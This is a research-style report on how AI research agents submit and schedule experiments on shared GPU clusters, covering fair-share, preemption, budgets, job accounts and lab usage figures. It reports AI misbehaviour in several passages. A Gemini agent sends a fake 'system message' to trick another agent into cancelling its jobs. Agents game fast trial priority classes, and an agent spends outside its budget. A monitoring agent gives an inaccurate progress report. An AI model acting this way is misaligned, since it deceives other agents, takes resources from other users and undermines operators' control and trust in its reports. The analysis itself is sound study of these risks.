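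A team that submits ten times as many jobs gets no higher rank, but it is more likely to have a job waiting when one of these gaps opens, such as when eight GPUs come free at three in the morning. Zheng and colleagues note that the Harvard agents kept working through nights and weekends. That cluster also had plenty of spare capacity. Its users consumed 724,120 GPU-hours in 26 days, at most about 58% of what 2,000 GPUs could supply, though some of the rest may have been unusable because of maintenance or restrictions on who could use certain machines. In a cluster like this, a low fair-share factor often delays an agent's jobs very little.

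A lab can put low-priority work in a separate class. At the University of Maryland, UMIACS has "scavenger" partitions, which always rank below the others and whose jobs the scheduler may stop when someone else needs the machines. The AI company Prime Intellect also ran research agents on a preemptible basis. In Kueue, administrators can give each queue a weight that sets how much of the unused quota it may borrow, according to Alauda's *Configuring fair sharing*. Running jobs on spare capacity seems to suit most agent experiments, because the GPUs would otherwise be idle and people can take them back.

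A very long queue can also keep Slurm from finding jobs it could start. Slurm's quick scheduling pass stops at the first job in a partition that it can't start, so anything lower down depends on backfill. By default, backfill considers 100 jobs in each cycle, according to SchedMD. If a highly ranked team's agent has 500 jobs waiting and none of them fits the current gap, Slurm may never reach another team's job that does.

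Administrators can raise that limit, but checking more jobs takes longer. At Michigan State University, according to ICER's *How Jobs are Scheduled*, the quick pass takes at most two seconds, while a backfill pass over the whole queue takes from two minutes to more than fifteen. Agents also add to the load by repeatedly checking whether their jobs have finished. Zheng and colleagues counted 3.18 scheduler queries per job for agents, compared with 1.87 for people.

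Administrators can limit how many jobs one user has waiting or running. Slurm can also cap how many jobs backfill starts for each user in a cycle, though by default it doesn't. These limits are crude because they count a one-minute test the same as a week of training, and an agent can get round them by packing several experiments into one job. But they keep the queue short enough for the scheduler to work through, which a limit on GPU-hours doesn't.

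### Preemption and urgent evaluations

Backfill can't start an urgent job on a full cluster, so the scheduler has to stop a running job to make room. In Kueue, a high priority class moves a job ahead of waiting jobs with a lower class, but according to the cloud company Verda's documentation, it doesn't evict running jobs unless an administrator has enabled preemption.

Kokolis and colleagues report that Meta's scheduler could preempt a job only after it had run for two hours, so that even the lowest-priority work made some progress. No job could run for longer than seven days. About 10% of jobs on the larger cluster ended in preemption.

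For the agent's two-and-a-half-hour jobs, the last half-hour would be at risk. The agent could avoid this by keeping every job under two hours. It could also split a long training run into short pieces and save its progress after each, though every piece would have to queue again. There is no evidence that agents at Meta did this, and a person could do the same. But an agent that reads the documentation and tries variations all night has a good chance of noticing that the rule makes short jobs safer than long ones.

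Preemption can also waste a lot of computing when no agent is involved. At Meta, large jobs usually had high priority and small jobs low priority, and Slurm automatically put a job back in the queue when faulty hardware stopped it. One 1,024-GPU job failed and returned to the queue 35 times. Restarting it caused 548 preemptions, which affected more than 7,000 GPUs. Kokolis and colleagues assume elsewhere that a job saves its progress every hour and so loses half an hour of work on average when it stops. On that assumption, restarting the job wasted about 3,500 GPU-hours of other people's work, more than four times what the forty overnight jobs would use.

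Without preemption or some other rule, a newcomer to a full queue depends on the goodwill of whoever got there first. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with AI agents on a real Slurm queue. One agent was using all of the capacity, which it needed to meet a deadline. A second agent then arrived and could run nothing unless the first paused or cancelled some of its jobs. Willingness to do so varied by 17 percentage points across five models, and Grok 4.3 was the most willing. Some newcomers tried to deceive the first agent when it refused. One Gemini agent sent a fake "system message" telling the first agent to run a command that would have cancelled all of that agent's jobs. The targets usually recognized the deception, but a lab shouldn't have to rely on that when the scheduler could share out the machines itself.

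Evaluations have the strongest case for running first, because they are short and a team may need the scores to decide whether to continue an expensive training run. Yet at Shanghai AI Laboratory, evaluations waited longer than any other kind of job. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* traces this to the scheduling policy. The laboratory reserved most of its machines for pretraining, while evaluations arrived in large batches and ran at lower priority on what was left. The laboratory had reason not to rely on preemption, because stopping and restarting large pretraining jobs wastes a lot of work.

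A lab could create an urgent class for evaluations, but anyone who can choose the label has a reason to use it. Zheng and colleagues describe how an agent could exploit a fast "trial" class by splitting a long computation into five-minute jobs and saving its progress between them, so that all of it gets trial priority. They present this as hypothetical, but on Harvard's cluster, 1.07% of agents' jobs went to a test partition with quick turnaround, compared with 0.29% of people's. Zheng and colleagues also saw agents run full production work on test partitions. Most of the extra use could still be genuine testing, which agents do a lot of.

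A lab can limit abuse of the urgent label by capping the number of GPUs that all urgent evaluations can use at once. If the cap is 64 GPUs on a cluster of 16,000, jobs with the label can't take more than 0.4% of the cluster, however many there are. Abuse would then mainly delay other urgent evaluations, and the people waiting for those would probably complain quickly. The lab could also reserve the label for a service that runs known evaluations, so that agents and researchers can't attach it to other jobs. Requiring a person to approve jobs above a certain size would do little here, because evaluations are small.

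Evaluations also finish sooner when they waste less of their GPU time. In one coding evaluation at the Shanghai laboratory, the GPU was working for only about half of the job. The rest of the time went to loading the model and preparing data at the start, and to testing the generated programs at the end. The laboratory moved these steps out of the GPU job and spread the work more evenly, which completed a set of evaluations up to 1.8 times as fast without lowering the priority of other jobs.

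### What cluster records show

A few large jobs used most of the GPU time in the Shanghai and SAKURAONE logs described earlier. The table compares those figures with others. Most of the detailed public logs date from before research agents were common.

| Cluster | Period | Group of jobs | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, Kalos | March to August 2023 | Evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% |
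| Shanghai, Kalos | March to August 2023 | Pretraining | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Shanghai, Seren | March to August 2023 | Pretraining | 0.9% | 69.5% |
| Meta, two clusters | 11 months, 2023–24 | About 4,000 GPUs | Under 1% | 12% |
| SAKURAONE | Early 2025 | 17 nodes or more | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Harvard | July 2026 | From users running agents | 55.8% | 42.7% |

The Shanghai laboratory's two clusters both served language-model development, but pretraining took a much smaller share of GPU time on Seren than on the other, partly because Seren also handled fine-tuning and experiments with models that process images as well as text. Meta's clusters ran a still wider mix of research.

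The mix of job sizes also changes within a single project. On SAKURAONE, Konishi and colleagues saw jobs on 17 to 32 nodes run steadily from mid-January to early March 2025, while the team continued pretraining existing models. From mid-February, jobs on 3 to 16 nodes became more common as the team moved on to fine-tuning. Quotas set in January may therefore no longer fit the project's jobs by March.

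Harvard's figures are the most relevant to agents. Users running agents made up 19.5% of the cluster's users, and their share of jobs was close to their share of GPU time. Their jobs used, on average, about 60% as many GPU-hours as other users' jobs. Unlike Shanghai's evaluations, these jobs use a large part of the cluster, so a GPU-hour quota affects them directly.

Zheng and colleagues sometimes attribute the 55.8% to users who run agents and sometimes to the agents themselves, so it may include jobs that those users submitted by hand. They also acknowledge that the two groups are different people. Researchers who adopt agents might have been heavy users anyway. A university cluster is also only a rough guide to an AI company, because it is open to many sciences and has no single leadership deciding which projects matter most.

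Almost a third of the agents' jobs finished within a minute, compared with 9.3% of people's jobs, and agents cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people. Among jobs longer than five minutes, the two groups' job lengths were similar. Agents seem to add many very short tests to an otherwise ordinary workload, so a scheduler has to make many more decisions for each GPU-hour it allocates.

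At Meta, people's priorities still largely determined which jobs ran. Kokolis and colleagues name each project's priority class and allocation as major factors. Meta has also built a scheduler called MAST, which chooses among data centres in different regions but leaves people to decide which projects come first. People had previously chosen the regions themselves, and had done it badly. Choudhury and colleagues, who developed MAST, reported in 2024 that high-priority work in the busiest region had needed 2.63 times as many GPUs as the region had, and that MAST reduced this ratio to 0.98.

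### Scheduling rules written by AI

AI has already written part of Borg, the scheduler Google uses to run its data centres. Borg has to fit jobs with different needs onto servers with different amounts of room. If a server runs out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, that capacity can't be used. Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to this problem, using a coding agent that rewrites a program many times with language models, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones.

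AlphaEvolve produced a short function that scores how well a job's needs match the resources a server has left. Engineers tested the function in a simulator on records of past work before putting it into use. Novikov and colleagues (2025) report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, which would otherwise have been stranded.

Google's alternative was to train a neural network by reinforcement learning to make these decisions. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's function performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Those advantages matter in a program that places nearly all of a company's work. If jobs start landing on the wrong servers, an engineer can read a few lines of code and find out why, which is much harder with a network's weights.

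The function also has a narrow job, which is to choose a server for work that Borg is already trying to place. It does not decide whether one team's experiment should run before another's. An AI-written rule for priorities would be a bigger step, even if it were equally readable, because there is no simulator score for which research matters most.

Some researchers have put a language model inside the scheduler instead. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM-Based Reasoning for Multiobjective HPC Job Scheduling (2025)* used a model to choose the order of 100 completed jobs from Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, assuming the machine started empty. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models (2025)* uses a model to assist an ordinary scheduler, and its test data include the code and logs of 500 training jobs from a 1,024-GPU cluster. A scheduler that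 can read an experiment's code might detect that a job submitted as an evaluation is really a training run, which no fair-share formula can do. But it could also misread the code, and an agent could write its code to make the job look urgent.

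## How an AI agent launches and repeats experiments

A scheduler can only rank jobs that have been submitted to it. A research agent submits jobs in a loop, using each result to choose the next experiment. A person has to start the loop and can stop it, but doesn't have to do anything in between.

In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents repeated this loop about 10,000 times in two weeks, or roughly 700 times a day, using about 14,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips.

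### One pass through the loop

The loop starts from written instructions. Prime Intellect, which builds tools for training AI models, kept them in a few text files. goal.md described the task, AGENTS.md contained the rules and an instruction to keep working independently, and plan.md held the current plan, which the agent could rewrite. A log file let a new session continue where the last one ended. Claude, one of the two agents, wrote nearly all of the first version of these files. A goal can also be as short as one sentence. In *Athanor*, the agents were instructed to raise a model's test score as high as possible, with no target or method specified.

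The agent then reads its earlier results and edits the training code. Safdar and Saadeldin had their agent write an entry in a research log before each submission, giving its reason for the change, any published work behind it, the exact edit and the expected amount of computing. People could read these entries at any time, but the job ran whether or not they had.

Submitting the job is the simplest step. Elie Bakouch, a research engineer at Prime Intellect, said the agents used sbatch, the standard Slurm command a researcher would type. Some systems check the code before submitting it. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their agents quick tests for syntax errors and oversized files, which catch many broken experiments before they use any GPU time.

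Agents spend most of the elapsed time waiting. In Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week study, queueing and training took about 90% of the time. Their agent at first kept checking the scheduler to see whether its job had finished, so they told it to end its turn after submitting, and an outside signal restarted it when the job left the queue. Athanor sends each result straight to the agent, so the agent uses no tokens while it waits and doesn't need to query the scheduler repeatedly.

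When the job ends, the agent reads the log for the score and any sign of what went wrong. Ning and colleagues measured how much this record helps by hiding it from some agents. Over 200 trials on one task, agents that could read about earlier trials found 16 improvements, while agents that knew only the current best score found three. The second group also kept repeating the mistake of running over the evaluation time limit, which it did in 61.5% of trials, against 19% for the first.

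The agent usually keeps a change only if it beats the current best, but the same code can score differently from one run to the next. If an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of five training steps, the best of the 100 will look about 12 steps better than it really is. Athanor's agents ran into this problem and rescored 23 of their best models. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. To account for random variation, Prime Intellect required a new record to pass a statistical test, which takes several runs of the same code.

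Most changes fail. Ning and colleagues' agents kept 45 of 1,197 trials, or under 4%. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent kept about a third of its changes in the early phases and 12% in the last.

The agent then proposes its next change, and the loop continues until it reaches a limit. Ning and colleagues set a default deadline of 48 hours and also ended a search after four hours without an improvement.

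### Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs

The task came from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. In the version Prime Intellect chose, contestants can change the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model's parameters at each step) and a few related settings, but not the model or its training data. The winner reaches a fixed level of error in the fewest steps, however long each step takes.

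The two agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Both used the company's idle machines. Bakouch (2026) told a conference audience in *the era of (auto) research* that the cluster cancelled an agent's job if a person wanted the machine it was using. A run took only 15 to 20 minutes, so little work was lost when a job was cancelled. People could take back the GPUs without having to judge the experiment running on them, but they also had no reason to look at it.

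The two agents worked in four phases. In the first, each searched alone and then wrote down its best ideas for the other. In the second, they could try only ideas that passed a novelty check. They started the third and fourth phases from their earlier work. In the fourth, they also used the latest public records, because human contestants had overtaken them by then.

| Phase | Claude Code, best steps | Codex, best steps |
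|---|---|---|
| 1, before sharing ideas | 3,100 | 3,296 |
| 1, after sharing ideas | – | 3,205 |
| 2, new ideas only | no improvement | no improvement |
| 3 | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| 4 | 2,930 | 2,950 |

The contest's baseline was 3,500 steps and the human record was 2,990. Claude Code beat the record by 60 steps, or 2%, and Codex by 40. These are real improvements on a contest that skilled people were actively working on, but the agents' final recipes combined and adjusted methods that human contestants had published.

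The failure of the second phase supports the same conclusion. Both agents proposed plenty of ideas, but neither could make any of them work. Bakouch said he had expected them to discover something new, but they instead combined existing papers in clever ways. This suggests that telling agents to be original isn't enough to get useful new ideas from them, though one short phase on one narrow problem can't establish that they never have any.

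Prime Intellect also lists some poor choices:

- When they tried a new optimiser, the agents often adjusted its special settings before its learning rate, which matters more, and gave up on methods that might have worked. SOAP, an optimiser that they dropped in the first phase, was part of both final recipes.
- Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down at the end of training, so it judged them on unfinished results.
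- Both agents kept adding components and rarely tested whether the old ones still helped. A thorough round of removals took about 20 steps off Claude's best result, a third of its final lead over the human record.
- Neither agent reliably checked for new public records once it had started.

Contra-Muon, one of the most useful methods, reached Claude only because Claude had stopped working and people restarted it. The new session downloaded the latest public submissions, which included the method. The people who restarted Claude hadn't chosen that experiment or any other, but the restart changed which experiments ran next.

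Every nine or ten hours, Claude concluded that it couldn't improve the record and waited for directions, despite instructions to continue. In the first phase, it sat idle for about 22 hours this way. Codex almost never stopped, but it could spend hours on small variations of the same settings. Each of Claude's pauses gave a person the chance to choose a new direction, but Bakouch says he mostly told it to continue and explore something new, which left the choice to the agent.

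People intervened about 100 times, or once per hundred runs. Most of these interventions were only checks on what an agent was doing. In the others, people enforced the contest's rules, moved an agent off a method it had fixed on, or restarted it. The number of interventions is a weak measure of how much people steered the work, because a few had a large effect. Early on, for example, the agents treated 3,500 steps as the target, and somebody had to tell them to keep improving on each new record. That correction affected thousands of later runs.

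Later, another agent took over much of the checking and posted progress reports for people to read. One report listed Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex had already reached 2,949. The agent had left out the better run because Codex hadn't saved it to the shared code repository. Nobody had told the agent to ignore unsaved runs, and it had counted Claude's unsaved runs. A person who relied on that report might have given up on the wrong agent. Prime Intellect found the error by looking at the data.

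### Who picks the next job

Prime Intellect's agents chose their experiments and submitted the jobs themselves. Other systems separate choosing an experiment from submitting the job, which makes it easier to see what a person could control.

*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Morgan Stanley. A language model called the Strategist reads the results so far and proposes experiments, and other copies of the model write the code. An ordinary Python program, the Dispatcher, submits the jobs to Slurm. When GPUs come free, it assigns them in a fixed order of priority. Repairs to failed experiments come first because the system has already spent GPU time on them, followed by analysis of finished experiments and then new ideas.

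A person can read a fixed program and predict what it will do, but the program can't distinguish a good experiment from a useless one. When Hogan and colleagues used a small model, GPT-5.1-mini, the model got a unit conversion wrong, ran 33 experiments with meaningless scores, and identified the mistake only after its budget had run out.

AlphaLab's agents can also bypass the Dispatcher, because they have a command line and can do anything there that a human user could, including submitting Slurm jobs directly. Ning and colleagues gave their agents less freedom. Each agent specialises in one part of the problem, such as the optimiser or the data, and can use GPUs through only one tool. This tool runs the checks, submits the job and records the result for every experiment.

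They also fixed each specialist's priority on the cluster before the search began. For one language-model task, the agents for architecture, optimiser and data had priority 10, and those for training schedule and systems had priority 9. People had to set these priorities before they knew which specialist would do best, and the systems agent ended up making most of the improvements. It found that part of the model was running on slow code, and later trials used the time saved by fixing it for more training. The lower priority probably did little harm here, because every role still got between 33 and 45 trials. With a wider gap in priority on a crowded cluster, a wrong guess could delay tests of the best ideas.

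Athanor gives agents the most control. They choose the data, the training method, when to evaluate and which model to submit, and the platform queues and runs whatever they request. Earlier versions had a form for each training recipe, an approval for each experiment and a central scheduler. ByteDance and its university partners removed all three because, in their experience, these constrained stronger agents more than they helped. They give no measurements to support this, but they did run a campaign without approvals. In it, four agents using Claude Opus 5.5 trained a small raw model for 104 hours and raised its average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 scored by the maker's own finished version.

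Jobs held the GPUs for 3,086 of the 3,315 available GPU-hours, and GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent less than 1% of the time. The agents spent only about 15 hours reasoning in total, because a typical turn took four seconds, while a typical RL job took 1.6 hours. But the GPUs were computing for only about 75% of the available hours, partly because some had to wait for the longest answer in a batch to finish.

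At $3.49 per GPU-hour, the GPU time cost about $10,800, and the agents' use of Claude cost $1,074. The first $2,400 or so brought the score to about 60, and the last six points cost about $8,000. The agents had no reason to stop at 60, since their goal was the highest possible score. The operator, who runs the campaign, controlled how long it lasted, extending the limit from the planned 72 hours to 144 and then ending the campaign at 104.

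Operators weren't supposed to give research advice, but they could state facts about the setup. After 15.8 hours, the operator told the agents that only the team's best model would count. The first agent copied a teammate's model 56 seconds later. From hour 21 on, every new best model combined the work of several agents. As with Prime Intellect's restart, a message with no scientific content changed which experiments ran.

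Safdar and Saadeldin's system, which runs only one job at a time, is the simplest and slowest. Its agent still made mistakes when using the cluster. It sometimes treated waiting jobs as running, and it tried to train models on the shared login machine, which other users need to connect to the cluster. People fixed each problem afterward by rewriting the agent's instructions.

| System | What picks the next experiment | What submits the job | Average per day |
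|---|---|---|---|
| Hogan and colleagues | One model, the Strategist | A fixed program | 25 to 100 experiments |
| Ning and colleagues | Ten specialist agents, on one task | A single tool | About 440 trials |
| *Athanor* | Four agents | The platform | About 115 jobs |
| Safdar and Saadeldin | One agent | The agent | About 2 jobs |
| Prime Intellect | Two agents | The agents | About 700 runs |

The rates come from each project's totals, and the experiments differ in size. Prime Intellect's agents ran about 67 times as many jobs as Safdar and Saadeldin's but used only about six times as many GPU-hours, because their average run took 1.4 GPU-hours, compared with 16 for Safdar and Saadeldin's.

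No person picked the individual experiments in any of these cases, even at two jobs a day. One researcher could easily have read and approved everything that Safdar and Saadeldin's agent submitted, but Safdar and Saadeldin left those choices to the agent because they wanted to study what it would do. A slow loop makes it possible for people to choose the experiments, but doesn't ensure that they will.

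### Budgets that stop the loop

An agent that never gets tired needs a limit from outside. The simplest is a cap on the number of experiments, such as the 50 that Hogan and colleagues allowed in each campaign. It says little about cost unless each experiment also has a maximum size. With both limits, a person can work out the most that a search can use:

GPU-hours ≤ number of trials × GPUs per trial × maximum hours per trial

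For Ning and colleagues' 200 trials on the language-model task, with eight GPUs and at most 90 minutes each, the bound is 2,400 GPU-hours.

A budget in money is more flexible. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, built one into a research environment whose agents have no GPUs of their own. An agent works in a small container with ordinary processors and sends requests to separate services for training, running models, evaluation and other computing. A typical run has $500 to spend, and the budget works like this:

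1. The platform gives the run a digital key, with its budget and permissions attached.
2. The agent sends a request with the key, for example to train a model on a new set of examples.
3. The training service asks a central authorisation service whether the key allows this and whether any money is left. If not, the service refuses.
4. If the answer is yes, the work starts. The agent can see the cost of a training run build up as it goes.
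5. When the work ends, the service charges its cost to the key.
6. Once the money is gone, the services refuse anything else that costs money, and the platform stops any training run still in progress.

The agent can check its balance at any time and decides whether to spend on more data, more training or more tests. Each agent had a total of $2,500 for five runs. GPT-6 Sol spent $162, Opus 5.5 spent $2,084, and Opus 5, which got the best results, spent $1,910. When Meng and colleagues doubled the budget to $1,000 per run for four runs, three scored higher than before, two of them only slightly, and one scored lower. None used the full budget. For these agents, the budget served as a limit on extreme spending and seldom determined which experiments they ran.

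An agent can overspend because the platform checks its budget before a job starts but charges for the job afterward. For example, if an agent with $10 left starts five $6 evaluations at once and no charge arrives until they finish, all five pass the check and the bill comes to $30. Stopping training runs midway limits the overspending for the most expensive kind of work. A platform could prevent it by setting aside the expected cost of each job before it starts, but this would require a good estimate.

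A meter also covers only the services connected to it. RSIGym bills the research agent's own thinking separately, and in one run an agent found a way to spend outside the budget before people stopped it. On a lab's cluster, the scheduler's quota serves the same purpose as the central service, but it can't limit what an agent spends on resources the scheduler doesn't manage, such as rented cloud servers or another company's models.

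### Whose name is on the job

Every job on a shared cluster belongs to an account. The account determines which quota the job counts against, what priority it gets and which files it can use. An agent may submit jobs under its user's account, an account of its own or a platform's account.

Running the agent under the user's account is the easiest option, because it needs no change to the cluster. AlphaLab's agents run this way, as do the agents on the Harvard cluster described earlier. The agent then has all the user's permissions, so if a researcher can cancel her own jobs, use an urgent priority class or read her team's unreleased models, an agent in her account can too. The forty overnight jobs would appear in the cluster's records as hers, alongside any she submitted by hand. Her team pays for them, which is fair, since she started the agent. But a manager who wanted to count the agents'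 jobs would have to infer which jobs were theirs, as Zheng and colleagues did at Harvard.

An agent with its own account can have narrower permissions than the person it works for, and the administrator can count its jobs with a simple query. If the account sits inside the team's, its jobs are still charged to the team and the agent brings no extra fair-share. One account per agent may still be too coarse, because if three researchers use the same agent, the record should also include who started each run. RSIGym solves this by giving each run its own key, so the ledger separates two runs even when both use the same model.

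On a platform such as Athanor, a service receives each agent's request and starts the job, so the cluster might list the service as the owner of every job. The details are then in the platform's own records. Athanor records each request before it starts any work, and links every trained model to the job, data and code that produced it. That's a better record than most clusters keep, but it covers only work that goes through the platform.

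The nonprofit evaluator METR found in early 2026 that agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI often had permissions comparable to those of human employees, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. One of the four companies gave its agents separate login credentials with their own limits, according to the law firm Akerman's summary. A company that does this can at least count the jobs its agents submit. The others can't distinguish agents' jobs from people's by an ordinary account name, though they may have different ways to do so.

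Even a perfect count of submissions would not show who chose the experiments. In AlphaLab, a fixed program submits jobs that a model proposed. A researcher might also run an agent's script from her own terminal, or tell an agent to run a sweep that she has fully defined. Anyone going by the account names would credit her with the agent's experiment and the agent with hers. The record for each job therefore needs separate entries for who proposed the experiment, who or what submitted it, and who started the loop.

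## How much of the labs' research agents now carry out

Prime Intellect and the university groups each ran a few agents and could count every job. OpenAI and Anthropic have hundreds of people working with agents, and most of their published figures cover how long the agents run, what they cost and how often they finish a task. The best place to start is OpenAI's September 2026 post on research acceleration, which Fortune (2026) called unusually granular.

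OpenAI says in the post that it has built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Agent-workdays

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent's running time, so 3.1 is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher. Until June, there had been fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's November update, the figure reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher in October. More than two-thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least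 four agents running at once.

The growth started from a low base, as the median researcher made only modest use of agents at the beginning of the year. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, median use in the research department, measured in output tokens, was 56 times its November 2025 level. That was the largest rise of any department; use among the lawyers grew 13-fold. By then, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), 99.8% of OpenAI employees' output tokens came from Codex, the company's agent program, rather than ChatGPT.

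An agent's running time is a poor measure of the work it does. Athanor's agents, for instance, spent most of their campaign waiting for jobs, and a count that included this waiting would rise whenever the cluster got busier. At OpenAI, the term "researcher" also covers people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

### More experiments, but also more computing

OpenAI also tracks how many experiments each active experimenter runs. In August 2026 the number was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, and it had risen along with the use of Codex.

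OpenAI cautions that its available computing has also grown significantly since 2025. Suppose a researcher ran ten experiments a week last year and her allocation then tripled, in line with Epoch AI's figure for the company's compute commitments. She could now run thirty of the same size without any agent, provided she had time to set them up. Agents may have given her that time, but the number of experiments alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from agents and how much from added computing. Comparing researchers who have similar allocations but use agents to different degrees would help, though the keenest experimenters may also have been the first to adopt agents.

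Some of the record may also be very small jobs, if OpenAI's agents run as many one-minute tests as the agents on the Harvard cluster do and each test counts as an experiment.

The September post doesn't give the share of jobs, or of GPU-hours, that agents submit, so its figures don't show whether people still choose the experiments. A lab could report the same 3.1 agent-workdays and record number of experiments whether agents write the code and researchers decide which jobs to launch, or agents launch everything and researchers read a summary in the morning.

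OpenAI returned to the subject in its November report, which has a section on research experiments. The Rundown AI's summary of that report covers running time, spending and success rates, but not who submitted the jobs.

### What the agents themselves cost to run

Research agents use computing both for the experiments they submit and for their own reasoning. Their reasoning also needs GPUs because it is inference, which means running a finished model rather than training it.

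In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, which are what outside customers pay. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The median for October was $2,400, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the top researchers' bills at $23,000 a day. At $3.49 per GPU-hour, the price in the Athanor campaign, the same money would rent this much computing:

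| Researcher | Spending per day | GPU-hours | GPUs running all day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, August | $600 | 172 | 7 |
| 90th percentile, August | $7,000 | 2,006 | 84 |
| Median, October | $2,400 | 688 | 29 |
| Top researchers, November report | $23,000 | 6,590 | 275 |

These figures are based on API prices and don't estimate how many GPUs the agents occupied. API prices include OpenAI's margin, so they overstate what the inference costs the company. If its real cost is a third of the list price, the August median falls from seven GPUs to between two and three. But list prices may be a fair measure of what OpenAI gives up by running the agents, because when chips are scarce, it could have sold the same inference to a customer.

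The agents' reasoning still seems to be a small part of the total. OpenAI had about 500 people in research in 2025. If each used $2,400 a day all year, the bill would be about $440 million, or under 1% of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI gives for the company's 2026 commitments. The true share could be several times higher, since OpenAI has probably hired more researchers since then and average daily use per person is well above the median. In the Athanor campaign, the agents' use of Claude made up about 9% of the combined bill for Claude and GPUs.

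A team's GPU quota may not cover the inference its research agents use, so a lab that counts only the jobs in its scheduler could miss usage equal to dozens of GPUs for one heavy user.

Heavy users spend far more than typical users. Among 100 researchers who fit the August figures, the top ten would each spend at least $7,000 a day, or at least $70,000 together, while the bottom fifty would spend at most about $30,000 in total. The rise in agent-workdays could therefore come largely from a minority who run many agents at once. If those researchers' agents also submit most of the jobs, a few people's goals shape much of what runs on the cluster. Spending alone can't show who submits most of the jobs, because an agent can use many tokens debugging code without submitting anything.

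### Which parts of the research agents do

A better description of agents' work has to say which tasks they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list for this purpose, modelled on O\*NET, a database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. O\*NET itself is too coarse. One of its tasks for computer scientists is to analyse problems that involve hardware and software, which could mean almost anything a lab does. Epoch AI lists more than sixty narrower tasks in six phases. The forty overnight jobs would go through them like this:

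| Phase | What it covers | In the overnight example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate | Leaders set the team's allocation, and the researcher sets the goal |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | The agent thinks of changes to test |
| Build | Code and datasets | The agent edits the training code |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models | The agent submits the jobs and watches them |
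| Analyse | Experiments and models | The agent reads the scores |
| Communicate | Findings, status, decisions | The agent writes a summary for the morning |

Allocating computing therefore belongs to "Decide", and launching a job belongs to "Run". An agent could launch nearly all of the jobs without allocating any of the computing. The boundary is less clear inside a research loop, where the agent also decides whether to continue or drop an idea.

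Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, the AI does large parts of the task under close direction and a person makes the decisions. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are subjective and that future AI systems may do research in ways that don't resemble these tasks.

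OpenAI used the taxonomy to classify its agents' output tokens. In January, most tokens went to research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the tokens.

That fits OpenAI's statement that people set its research priorities, but it is weak evidence because token counts measure how much an agent writes, not what effect it has. A training script can run to thousands of tokens, while an instruction to drop one line of research and scale up another takes about a dozen. Prime Intellect's agents kept their plan in one short file and chose about 10,000 runs. An agent can also influence a decision without planning anything, by choosing which results go into the summary a manager reads.

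As agents have provided more technical help, OpenAI researchers have asked their colleagues for less. Several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance has declined in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts have also fallen in one of the main channels for asking other teams for help. This saves a lot of time, but the people who ran the office hours have probably lost one way of finding out what other researchers were running.

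OpenAI's figures on finished tasks give some idea of how much direction agents need. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and sorted tasks by how long they would take a person. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The November figures measure something slightly different, which is the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without any help:

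| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks also changed. Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had stayed the same. The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably include many of those that depend most on judgement, such as deciding whether to follow up an ambiguous result with a larger run.

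Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference systems. So agents do fairly well at the monitoring work that researchers increasingly hand over to them.

Interventions range from correcting a file path to telling the agent to abandon its hypothesis, so not all of them are decisions about research. A task may also have no interventions because a researcher specified it so fully that there was nothing left to decide.

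OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its researchers in November. The median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Interviewees still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, agents have already contributed to "Design" on a flagship model, even though planning accounts for a tiny share of the agents' tokens.

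### What other labs disclose

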